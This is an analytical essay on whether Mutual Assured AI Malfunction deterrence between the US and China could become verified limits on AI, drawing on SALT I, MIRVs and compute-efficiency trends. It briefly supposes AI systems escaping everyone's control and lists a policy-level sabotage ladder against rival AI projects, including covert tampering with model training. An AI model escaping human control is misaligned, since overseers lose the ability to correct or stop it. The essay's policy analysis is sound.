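# Do AI timelines leave time for deterrence to mature into verified restraint?

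## What would it mean for deterrence to mature into verified restraint?

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing a rival that it would fail or do them more harm than good. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each deterred a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons safe to retaliate. This left them in mutual vulnerability, where each side could do the other unacceptable harm and neither could prevent it. The two governments later added verified restraint, meaning agreed limits on a capability or activity, with ways for each side to check that the other complies. Some writers on AI policy hope that today's AI powers, chiefly the United States and China, will follow the same order, first threatening each other's AI projects and later agreeing to limits they can check. But AI is changing faster than missiles did, so the limits may come too late to be effective.

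### Fear and limits

Nuclear history shows why fear of the other side does not amount to restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces the American side of that history. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States led in nuclear weapons and built more of them to keep its lead. As the lead shrank, planners turned to the secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. By the early 1960s they had arrived at mutual assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that neither state could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on building larger weapons, putting several warheads on one missile and working on defences. Fujimoto and Benz attribute arms control to the instability this competition produced. The two governments signed their first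 limits on strategic weapons in 1972, about ten years after the doctrine of MAD took hold.

A government that relies on deterrence alone knows what it can do to its rival but not what the rival is building, so it plans for the worst, and the rival does the same. A limit that both sides can check removes some of this guesswork. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, without relying on a Soviet declaration.

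Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI has an equivalent yet. Researchers have methods for looking inside a neural network, but none produces evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is more promising to measure. People often count it in arithmetic operations, and it comes from physical chips housed in buildings. Proposals for AI verification tend to start with those chips and buildings.

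Governments also have weaker tools called confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and incident notices, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far is of this kind. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

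After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced something closer to a limit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and China's record of the meeting adds little, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. An understanding that the public knows only from a television interview may still influence the two armies, but it gives neither of them anything to inspect.

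### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that aims at dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

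Their reasoning starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state builds it and keeps control, that state may be able to develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps including weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, the other states are still in danger. A rival has reason to fear both outcomes and little reason to trust a promise of peaceful use, so it will want to stop the project before completion. Since every capable state can reason this way, each should expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance.

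The three authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. At present, AI assists human researchers. The worry is that a recursion could speed up research so much that a state a few months behind when its rival's recursion began could soon be hopelessly behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month.

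Sabotage under MAIM would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival to learn what it is doing and where. Next, insiders or hackers would covertly tamper with the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than its makers expected and they may not know why. If that is not enough, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling. The next step would be physical strikes on data centres, followed by threats against things unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors present physical strikes as a last resort. The steps are meant to let a state show growing alarm, and its rival stop, before it comes to physical strikes.

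All this assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives several reasons to think so. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but this would take time and money away from the race it was trying to win.

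Those facts could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, worry that if developers learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, the lower steps will disappear and only the threat of missile strikes will remain. They consider that situation dangerously unstable.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name implies. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to dismiss some objections. They argue, for instance, that it matters little whether the victim can prove who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of sabotage deters either way. But a state that relies on MAIM must notice the dangerous project in time, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked. AI Frontiers' critical essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*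 is named for this difficulty.

Another objection is that the threat gives a state little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival who will not stop. They argue that threats aimed at recursion in particular would push the rival towards less risky methods. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, and if it ignored every warning, other states would learn early what it intended.

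This seems a fair defence of MAIM as better than nothing. It is a weaker defence of MAIM as a way to gain time for a treaty, because negotiators have less time if a rival continues more slowly under sabotage than if it stops.

### Deterrence as a bridge

Gaining time is nonetheless a large part of the proposal's purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence can start from what nations can do unilaterally and "mature into a system of international verification". At the start, each state uses its own spies and hackers without needing anyone's consent, and the simplest forms of MAIM require no new treaty.

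Spying gives a state only a partial picture, so it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Both sides would do better if each could show the other that it was not running a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two ways to do this: location verification, which establishes where AI hardware is, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They think these could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage as the basis of deterrence.

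The threat of sabotage would remain after an agreement was reached, as the means of enforcing it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt to development unless they could detect and stop violations. They also doubt that governments will hurry to build verification without a strong reason. In their view, deterrence provides that reason, as well as the penalty for violations.

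The argument about incentives is plausible, though some incentives work against openness. An inspection that reassures a rival also reveals where the cooling plant is, so a state that still expects sabotage has some reason to refuse. The argument also lacks a schedule. Even if two governments would both gain from verification, they could take three years or thirty to agree on it.

MAD has had to work for most of a century, but Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM need only hold off destabilising AI development "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* to last for decades either. They discuss inspections and a joint off-switch, and they draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so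 agreed to stay vulnerable. They also imagine states one day carrying out a recursion, slowly and under multilateral supervision.

This makes MAIM easier to defend in one respect, since deterrence would have to last only a few years rather than eighty. But it also means that MAIM will have failed in its purpose if nobody has built the verification by then, even if deterrence has held.

### Two durations

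"Some years" is enough only if governments can get from working deterrence to verified limits before AI makes such limits useless. To do so, they must decide what to limit, agree on the terms, give them some legal or political form, and build a verification system that both sides accept.

Limits could become useless in several ways. A state might complete a recursion and become safe from sabotage, and so no longer need an agreement. AI systems might escape everyone's control. Or a limit might stay in force but no longer prevent the danger. For example, a cap on compute would stop working if developers learned to get the same capability from a small fraction of the compute.

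A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability. People who argue about timelines often have different levels in mind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and they report that many people now expect such systems within a decade. Wang sounds more urgent. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wrote in November 2026 that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequences.

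Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, while their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. A long timeline can still end in a fast takeoff. Governments might then have many quiet years, followed by almost no time between the first unmistakable danger and the last chance to act on it. With a short timeline and a slow takeoff, they would be alarmed sooner but have longer to respond.

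The two durations also affect each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides' AI development, so a MAIM regime that worked would add to the time available. AI progress can add to the time needed. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, observe that arms negotiations are slow and that the state of the art in AI may have advanced by the time they finish. The agreed terms could then apply to outdated systems.

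There are three possibilities. Governments may have enough time to negotiate at their usual pace, because AI advances slowly or because deterrence holds it back. They may have too little, in which case deterrence might postpone a conflict but would not lead to verified restraint. Or they may have enough only if they shorten the process, for instance by preparing agreements in advance or choosing a quicker legal form than a treaty. At the nuclear pace of about ten years, counted from the publication of *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, the first agreed limits would arrive around 2035. That is early enough if such systems arrive in 2047, as the survey estimates, but it leaves little or no margin if they arrive within ten years. The sooner they arrive, the more of the process governments would have to cut.

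## How long did the United States and the Soviet Union take to reach SALT?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty on missile defences, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Reaching these agreements took about fifteen years if we count from August 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The time is much shorter if we count from later starting points.

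| Starting point | Time to the signing | What filled the time before the next row |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet ICBM test, August 1957 | 14 years 9 months | Crises over Berlin and Cuba; the first reconnaissance satellites |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 years 7 months | The 1963 agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing |
| First US proposal for a missile freeze, January 1964 | 8 years 4 months | The Soviet build-up; the war in Vietnam |
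| Glassboro summit, June 1967 | 4 years 11 months | Soviet reluctance; the invasion of Czechoslovakia; a new US president |
| Opening of SALT, November 1969 | 2 years 6 months | Disagreement about which weapons to limit |
| Understanding on the outline, May 1971 | 1 year | Bargaining over detailed terms |

1957 is an early date to start the count, because one test did not give the Soviet Union a missile force. In September 1961, American intelligence still estimated that it had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The historian James Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that President John F. Kennedy had realised by August 1963 that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. If the count should start when both countries were vulnerable, nine years (1963 to 1972) is a fairer figure than fifteen (1957 to 1972).

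### Counting missiles without inspectors

A limit on missiles is of little use to a government that cannot count its rival's missiles, and the Soviet Union did not want foreigners counting missiles on its territory. During the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it flatly refused international safeguards there, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's once-confidential history of the Johnson presidency (2025).

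Satellites offered a way round this. Until 1960 the United States relied on spy planes, but these covered only parts of the Soviet Union, and Soviet forces shot one down that May. In August 1960 American crews recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite, and the Soviet Union had photographic satellites from 1962. Missile silos are easy to count in satellite photographs because they are large, stay in one place and take many months to build.

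Before 1964, American and Soviet proposals covered strategic weapons only as part of "general and complete disarmament", a set of sweeping schemes that failed. In January 1964, the United States first proposed dealing with these weapons separately, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a State Department narrative hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. It suggested that the two sides explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons.

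The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept it there. In March 1967 Adrian Fisher, a senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told colleagues that a freeze at that point would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, though the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in shorter-range missiles and in defences. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had already complained that Washington was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing situation.

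The United States stopped adding strategic missiles in 1967, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines, but the Soviet Union kept building. It had about 1,000 ICBMs when SALT opened and about 1,500 when SALT ended, and was deploying some 200 a year.

### Getting Moscow to the table

By 1966 the Soviet Union had also begun to put anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, around Moscow. Johnson's officials thought this would set off another round of building. If one country defends itself, its rival fears that its retaliatory missiles will no longer get through, and adds more to overwhelm the defence. The first country then builds more too, and neither is safer. Johnson made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a letter of January 1967. Kosygin was not persuaded, and told reporters in London the next month that defences save lives and do not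 cause arms races.

Kosygin said he was willing to talk, provided the talks also covered offensive weapons, and Johnson accepted. On 23 March the American ambassador proposed starting in Moscow on 12 April. Officials in Washington had not yet agreed on what to ask for, but they decided to go ahead anyway. The Soviet government did not reply to the proposal.

Johnson tried again in person when he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, compiled the leaders' remarks on arms in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Over lunch, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. Kosygin seems to have concluded that the Americans wanted to limit only defensive weapons. He said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called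 offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later, Johnson asked repeatedly when and where their representatives could meet, and Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin at the lunch as "bemused". It also reports that a Soviet diplomat later told an American official that McNamara should have made his argument to Kosygin privately instead of in front of so many people. The diplomat added that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that diplomats had struggled because opponents, apparently in the military, raised technical points they could not dispute.

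That September McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" missile defence of its own, chiefly against China. Kosygin agreed to talks in June 1968, a year after Glassboro. On 20 August he proposed that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia the same day, and Johnson put off the summit announcement he had planned for the 21st.

The invasion explains only part of the delay until 1969, a period that histories of SALT often skip. Johnson sounded out Moscow again in September 1968 and found it receptive, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. By mid-November his national security adviser thought the Soviet leaders were "clearly ready to go". But Nixon, who had just won the election, let Moscow know that he objected to a summit before he took office. Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara, warned in late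 November that a Nixon team might need a year to get ready. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

### Two and a half years of talks

The administration spent most of Clifford's year on preparation. This ran from 27 January to 12 November 1969, according to the chapter dates in the Office of the Historian's *SALT I, 1969–1972*. In July the administration set up a Verification Panel to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance with an agreement. The panel soon became the main place where American agencies debated the technical side of SALT, and it had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, according to the Office of the Historian.

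Once the delegations met, they could not agree on what counted as a strategic weapon. Soviet negotiators wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That definition would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened Western Europe. The Americans said those bombers protected their allies and that the talks should cover only intercontinental weapons.

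The Soviet side then proposed to limit missile defences alone and leave offensive weapons for later. The United States refused because such a treaty would have let the Soviet missile build-up continue. The stalemate lasted from August 1970 until 20 May 1971, when the two governments announced that they would finish a permanent treaty on missile defences and agree on some limits on offensive weapons at the same time. Top officials in Nixon's and Brezhnev's governments had settled this, rather than the delegations. Cameron explains that the White House pushed for it then because Nixon had little to show for his policies on Vietnam or China and needed a success somewhere.

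The details took another year. On 23 May 1972, three days before the signing, Brezhnev told the Americans "very irritably" that "you cannot put large missiles into small holes" (Steven Aftergood, *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control*, 2010).

### What the agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited a nationwide missile defence but allowed each country two defence sites. Each country could have 200 interceptors in total, a limit they later lowered to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The treaty had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk.

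The Interim Agreement lasted five years and froze launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The United States kept 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618, including those still under construction. At sea, the United States could go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling older launchers as they added new ones. Neither could start new fixed silos for ICBMs, convert silos for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones, or significantly enlarge its silos. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

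Both agreements relied for verification on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and sensors, which check compliance without entering the other side's territory. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. Under the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, each also promised not to hide things deliberately, but did not have to change its existing construction practices. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met to address questions about how the agreements were working.

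What satellites could see strongly influenced these terms. In 1967 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected to relying on American intelligence alone, at least for anything beyond fixed land-based missiles, and the CIA had doubts too. The 1972 agreement was strictest on fixed silos and did not cover mobile ICBMs. The Americans wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviets refused, so the United States could only declare that it would regard deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

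### Waiting and working

For most of the period from 1957 to 1972, nobody was negotiating limits on strategic weapons. Nearly four and a half years passed between the American proposal of January 1964 and Kosygin's agreement to talks in June 1968. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of president then delayed the talks by several more months.

The work that would have been hard to skip took much less time. Nixon's preparations began in January 1969, forty months before the signing, and a stalemate that the leaders ended in May 1971 took up nine of those months. The remaining time, a little over two and a half years, went to studying the options, getting American agencies to agree and bargaining over terms.

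Even that may be too long, because Johnson's government had been prepared to send a delegation in September 1968, so Nixon's officials must have repeated some earlier work. It could also be too short. By 1969 both countries had spent years operating satellites and arguing about missile defence, and negotiators who started in 1964 would have had to do some of this during the talks. Some of the wait therefore served as preparation, although nobody planned it that way.

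### Learning, parity or technology?

Whether AI powers would need as long depends on what delayed the United States and the Soviet Union. A lack of technology best explains the early years, because before 1960 the United States could not have checked a limit on missiles without inspectors. But both countries had reconnaissance satellites by 1962, ten years before they signed the first SALT agreements, so an inability to count missiles cannot explain the rest of the delay.

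Learning is a more plausible explanation for the late 1960s. In 1967 Kosygin defended missile defences, but a few years later Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty that covered only those defences. McNamara's argument against them may have persuaded Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union also had a simpler motive, since by then it faced an American defence system more advanced than its own.

Parity, or rough equality in strategic forces, fits the timing best. Moscow stalled while it was far behind and began negotiating as it caught up. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives this as the reason the superpowers reached no agreements like SALT until the 1970s. Cameron's account is broadly compatible, though he puts more weight on other pressures, including nuclear proliferation and the American public's weariness with the Cold War. A single case, complicated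 for much of its length by the Vietnam War, is not enough to separate these causes cleanly.

If parity did set the pace, fifteen years is not a reliable guide for AI. The Soviet Union caught up as fast as it could dig silos and build submarines, and AI developers may catch up faster. Anthropic, an American AI company, has a model called Mythos that is unusually good at breaking into software. Ferguson cites the company's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Rivals that close could reach parity, lose it and regain it in the time SALT's negotiators spent on one stalemate.

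The two and a half years of negotiation are harder to dismiss, because they depended more on people than on missiles. Agencies had to agree on a position, and delegations had to find out what the other side meant. If Washington and Beijing had opened formal talks on AI limits when Trump and Xi met in September 2026, and had moved at SALT's speed, they would sign in March 2029. If that meeting was more like the Glassboro summit, where the leaders could not agree even to begin talks, they would sign in August 2031. SALT's negotiators also had a proven way to count what they were limiting, which AI negotiators do not yet have.

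### Would a leader accept limits before parity?

A country that is ahead may see little reason to stop, because a limit would hold it back more than it would its rival, and it can hope to do better by carrying on. Two American statements from May 2026, both reported by Ferguson, offer some support for this view. When Trump postponed an order on voluntary oversight of AI models, he said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Anthropic argued that American policy should aim to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

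Yet in the 1960s the United States asked for talks while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Washington gave up little by making its proposals, since most of them would have preserved its lead. In at least one exception, Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, drafted an offer in 1967 to bring American ICBM launchers down to the Soviet number if Moscow cut its medium-range and submarine launchers to 656. The government took no formal action on it.

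A leading state might also accept limits because it is unsure what its lead is worth. In March 1967, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for maintaining superiority, but McNamara doubted that anyone could give the word a useful meaning. That September he said publicly that the United States had superiority in deliverable explosive power, but that the Soviet Union could still do it unacceptable damage. Nixon worried instead that the United States could not keep up. The Soviet Union was adding missiles every year, while his missile defence programme passed the Senate by a single vote in August 1969.

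This reasoning applies only in part to AI. An American government cannot be sure how far ahead it is or how long its lead will last, which is a reason to accept a limit while it can still get good terms. But McNamara's doubts rested on his certainty that the Soviet Union could retaliate. Nobody can be as sure that a lead of several months in AI is useless. If an intelligence recursion might turn that lead into a decisive advantage, uncertainty could just as well be a reason for the leading country to keep going. The threat of sabotage under MAIM would have to be credible enough that the country had no hope of gaining that advantage.

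Ferguson thinks the position of the country that is behind has also changed. In his view, China needs to discuss limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American cyberattack. The Soviet Union drew the opposite conclusion when it was behind in 1967, but it could expect to catch up. China's interest in a limit probably depends on whether its leaders expect to catch up too.

Parity also need not mean equality in everything. In 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, and the United States had more warheads and long-range bombers. In *Competitive arms control*, John Maurer (2022) argues that a central purpose of SALT for American leaders was to steer the competition towards areas where they had the advantage. His earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the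 ABM Treaty. In AI, by Ferguson's account, the United States leads in advanced chips and the best models, while China leads in electricity generation, the speed at which it builds data centres and the supply of gallium and germanium. A bargain between them would not have to wait until their models were equally good. As in SALT, each side would probably accept limits where it feared losing and remain free to race where it expected to win.

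## Why did SALT I leave multiple warheads unlimited, and could AI outrun a limit in the same way?

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed it, the United States was already putting several warheads on missiles that had carried only one. Both countries' arsenals grew quickly for the rest of the decade while the launcher numbers stayed near their limits. A cap on the compute used to train AI could fail similarly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

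### How one launcher came to hold several warheads

The new technology was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target. The missile's main rockets lift a small manoeuvring platform, known as a bus, into space. The bus uses its thrusters to steer onto a course for the first target, releases a warhead, then changes course and releases the next. The warheads can land a hundred miles or more apart. An older design, the MRV, only scattered its warheads around a single target.

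From a satellite, a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or three. The United States replaced 550 of its Minuteman missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, raising the total on those launchers from 550 to 1,650. Its new submarine missile, Poseidon, typically carried about ten. By common estimates, which include bombs on aircraft, the American strategic arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 9,000 in 1980, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 2,000 to at least 6,000.

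MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy half of its rival's. With ten per missile, it could attack every silo with 200 missiles and keep 800. American officials came to fear something close to this. According to the Department of Defense's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with large MIRV payloads could have wiped out the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

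### The last stage anyone could watch

The United States first flight-tested missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in August 1968. SALT opened fifteen months later, and the first Minuteman IIIs, which carried MIRVs, entered service in June 1970. Negotiators therefore had about seven months to stop MIRVs before one side deployed them.

Flight tests were the last part of the programme that a rival could easily observe. Radars and ships near a test range can follow a missile to its target and tell several warheads on separate courses from one. A country that could not flight-test a weapon as complicated as a MIRV could not deploy it with much confidence. After the tests, the warheads were hidden inside the noses of missiles in silos. A ban on further tests could have been monitored without on-site inspections, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear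 policy. A senior advisory committee under John McCloy told the Nixon administration so at the time.

In spring 1970, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had long refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, which would have left both countries free to test.

Each proposal favored the country that made it. Under the American proposal, the United States, which had been testing MIRVs for twenty months, could have kept building them for storage, while the Soviet Union, which had not tested any, could not have caught up. Under the Soviet proposal, the Soviet Union could have caught up, and the United States would have had no good way to check what Soviet factories were making. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, attributes the failure to the Soviet counterproposals,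 but American officials had good reason to expect that Moscow would reject inspections.

The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States.

### Why the two governments missed it

The speed of the technology only partly explains why SALT I left multiple warheads unlimited. The first American deployment came just 22 months after the first test, and Nixon's officials spent most of 1969 preparing for the talks, which left little time to agree on a limit. But the United States set the pace of its own tests and could have suspended them while the talks began, so speed does not explain why Washington let the opportunity pass.

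Bureaucratic interest explains more. Officials in the State Department wanted a ban, and the Pentagon and the White House opposed one. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* in 1983 that, because of the mood in the country during the Vietnam War, the administration did not want to give up its only funded offensive strategic programme while the Soviet Union was building missiles so fast. Kissinger was defending his own record, but the 1972 briefing paper makes the same point: apart from MIRVs, the United States had no offensive programme under way, and its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s.

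The United States also wanted to keep its advantage. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) reports that Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment of multiple warheads, which suggests they did not expect much from the version they offered in Vienna. Kissinger admits they doubted the Soviet Union could soon make its missiles accurate enough to threaten American ones, and adds that the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls his accounts "a bit disingenuous" and asks why the United States would only hint about something so important.

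The pursuit of advantage seems the best explanation, though it is hard to separate from the bureaucratic one. MIRVs were the only new offensive weapon the United States had under way, and it was well ahead in them. William Hyland, who served on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a passage quoted in the same post that the decision changed strategic relations "to the detriment of American security". Kissinger came to think that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. During the follow-up talks, he asked whether the United States might let the Soviet Union have more launchers in exchange for an American lead in missiles with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, told him that such a lead was worthless if American missiles lacked accuracy and could not carry heavy payloads.

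### Limiting MIRVs after the fact

Potter (1977) called it a myth that a verifiable ban on MIRVs was no longer possible once the United States had finished testing and begun deployment. Later treaties partly bear him out. SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but the US Senate never approved, allowed each of them 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Because it was hard to verify what was inside a missile, the negotiators agreed to count every missile of a given type as having MIRVs if the country had ever tested that type with them. This rule depended on flight tests, which both sides could still watch.

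START I, signed in July 1991, was the first of these treaties to limit the total number of warheads. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and let inspectors check that missiles carried no more. It came into force in December 1994, 26 years after the first American MIRV test. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never came into force. The United States later cut its Minuteman IIIs from up to three warheads each to one, though no such ban was in force (Peterson, 2016, *The Second Coming of MIRVs*). By then China had begun to deploy MIRVs, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

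Limits were still possible after the test stage had passed, but the superpowers took nearly eleven years to sign one on MIRVs. The limit that came into force required inspectors at missile bases, which the Soviet Union had refused throughout SALT I.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Several proposals for regulating AI use training compute to decide which models to cover. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an independent body should test every model above a compute threshold. Anthropic's accompanying framework sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework also calls for a yearly review and a later switch to thresholds based on capability, because the compute needed for a dangerous model is likely to fall.

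Anthropic's threshold only triggers testing. An international agreement might use a similar number to cap what anyone may train, and the same weakness would then matter more. Researchers find better neural network designs, training data and training methods, which let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls by a factor of *g*^*t* over *t* years. SALT I took thirty months to negotiate, so *t* is 2.5 for that period, and the Interim Agreement then lasted five years.

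| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall in compute needed over 30 months of talks | What a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations needs at the signing | Further fall over a five-year agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | about 4-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | about 19-fold |
| 3 times | about 16-fold | 6.4 × 10²³ | about 240-fold |
| 6 times | about 88-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | about 7,800-fold |

If negotiators set the compute cap on the first day of talks and never changed it, a developer at the cap on signing day could build a more capable system than the cap allowed when the talks began. At the middle rate, that system would have taken 16 times as much compute at the start of talks. At the highest rate, it would have taken 88 times as much.

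Nobody knows which row is right. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every 8 months, which is a fall by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a halving every 5 months (a factor of just over 5 a year) to one every 14 months (a factor of 1.8). The estimate was based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which is only loosely related to the skills that worry governments, such as hacking or AI research. The gains may also depend on scale, so a method that saves a lot of compute in a large training run may save little in a small one.

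The rate may have risen since then. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This finding concerns overall progress rather than savings in compute, so it does not show that the yearly gain has doubled. But a negotiator who relied on data from before 2024 would be taking a risk.

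A compute cap would still remove one source of progress, since developers have improved their models by using more compute as well as by using it more efficiently. The SALT I freeze was useful in the same way, because it stopped the Soviet build-up of launchers. A cap on a developer's total compute would do more than a cap on each training run, because researchers also need compute to test new methods.

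AI is harder to limit than MIRVs in one respect. MIRVs were a single large step that the United States had to test in the open, whereas algorithms improve gradually and a developer can test a new training method inside its own data centre. A rival may learn of the method only when someone publishes it, leaks it or releases a model that is better than expected for its compute.

### What could negotiators limit instead?

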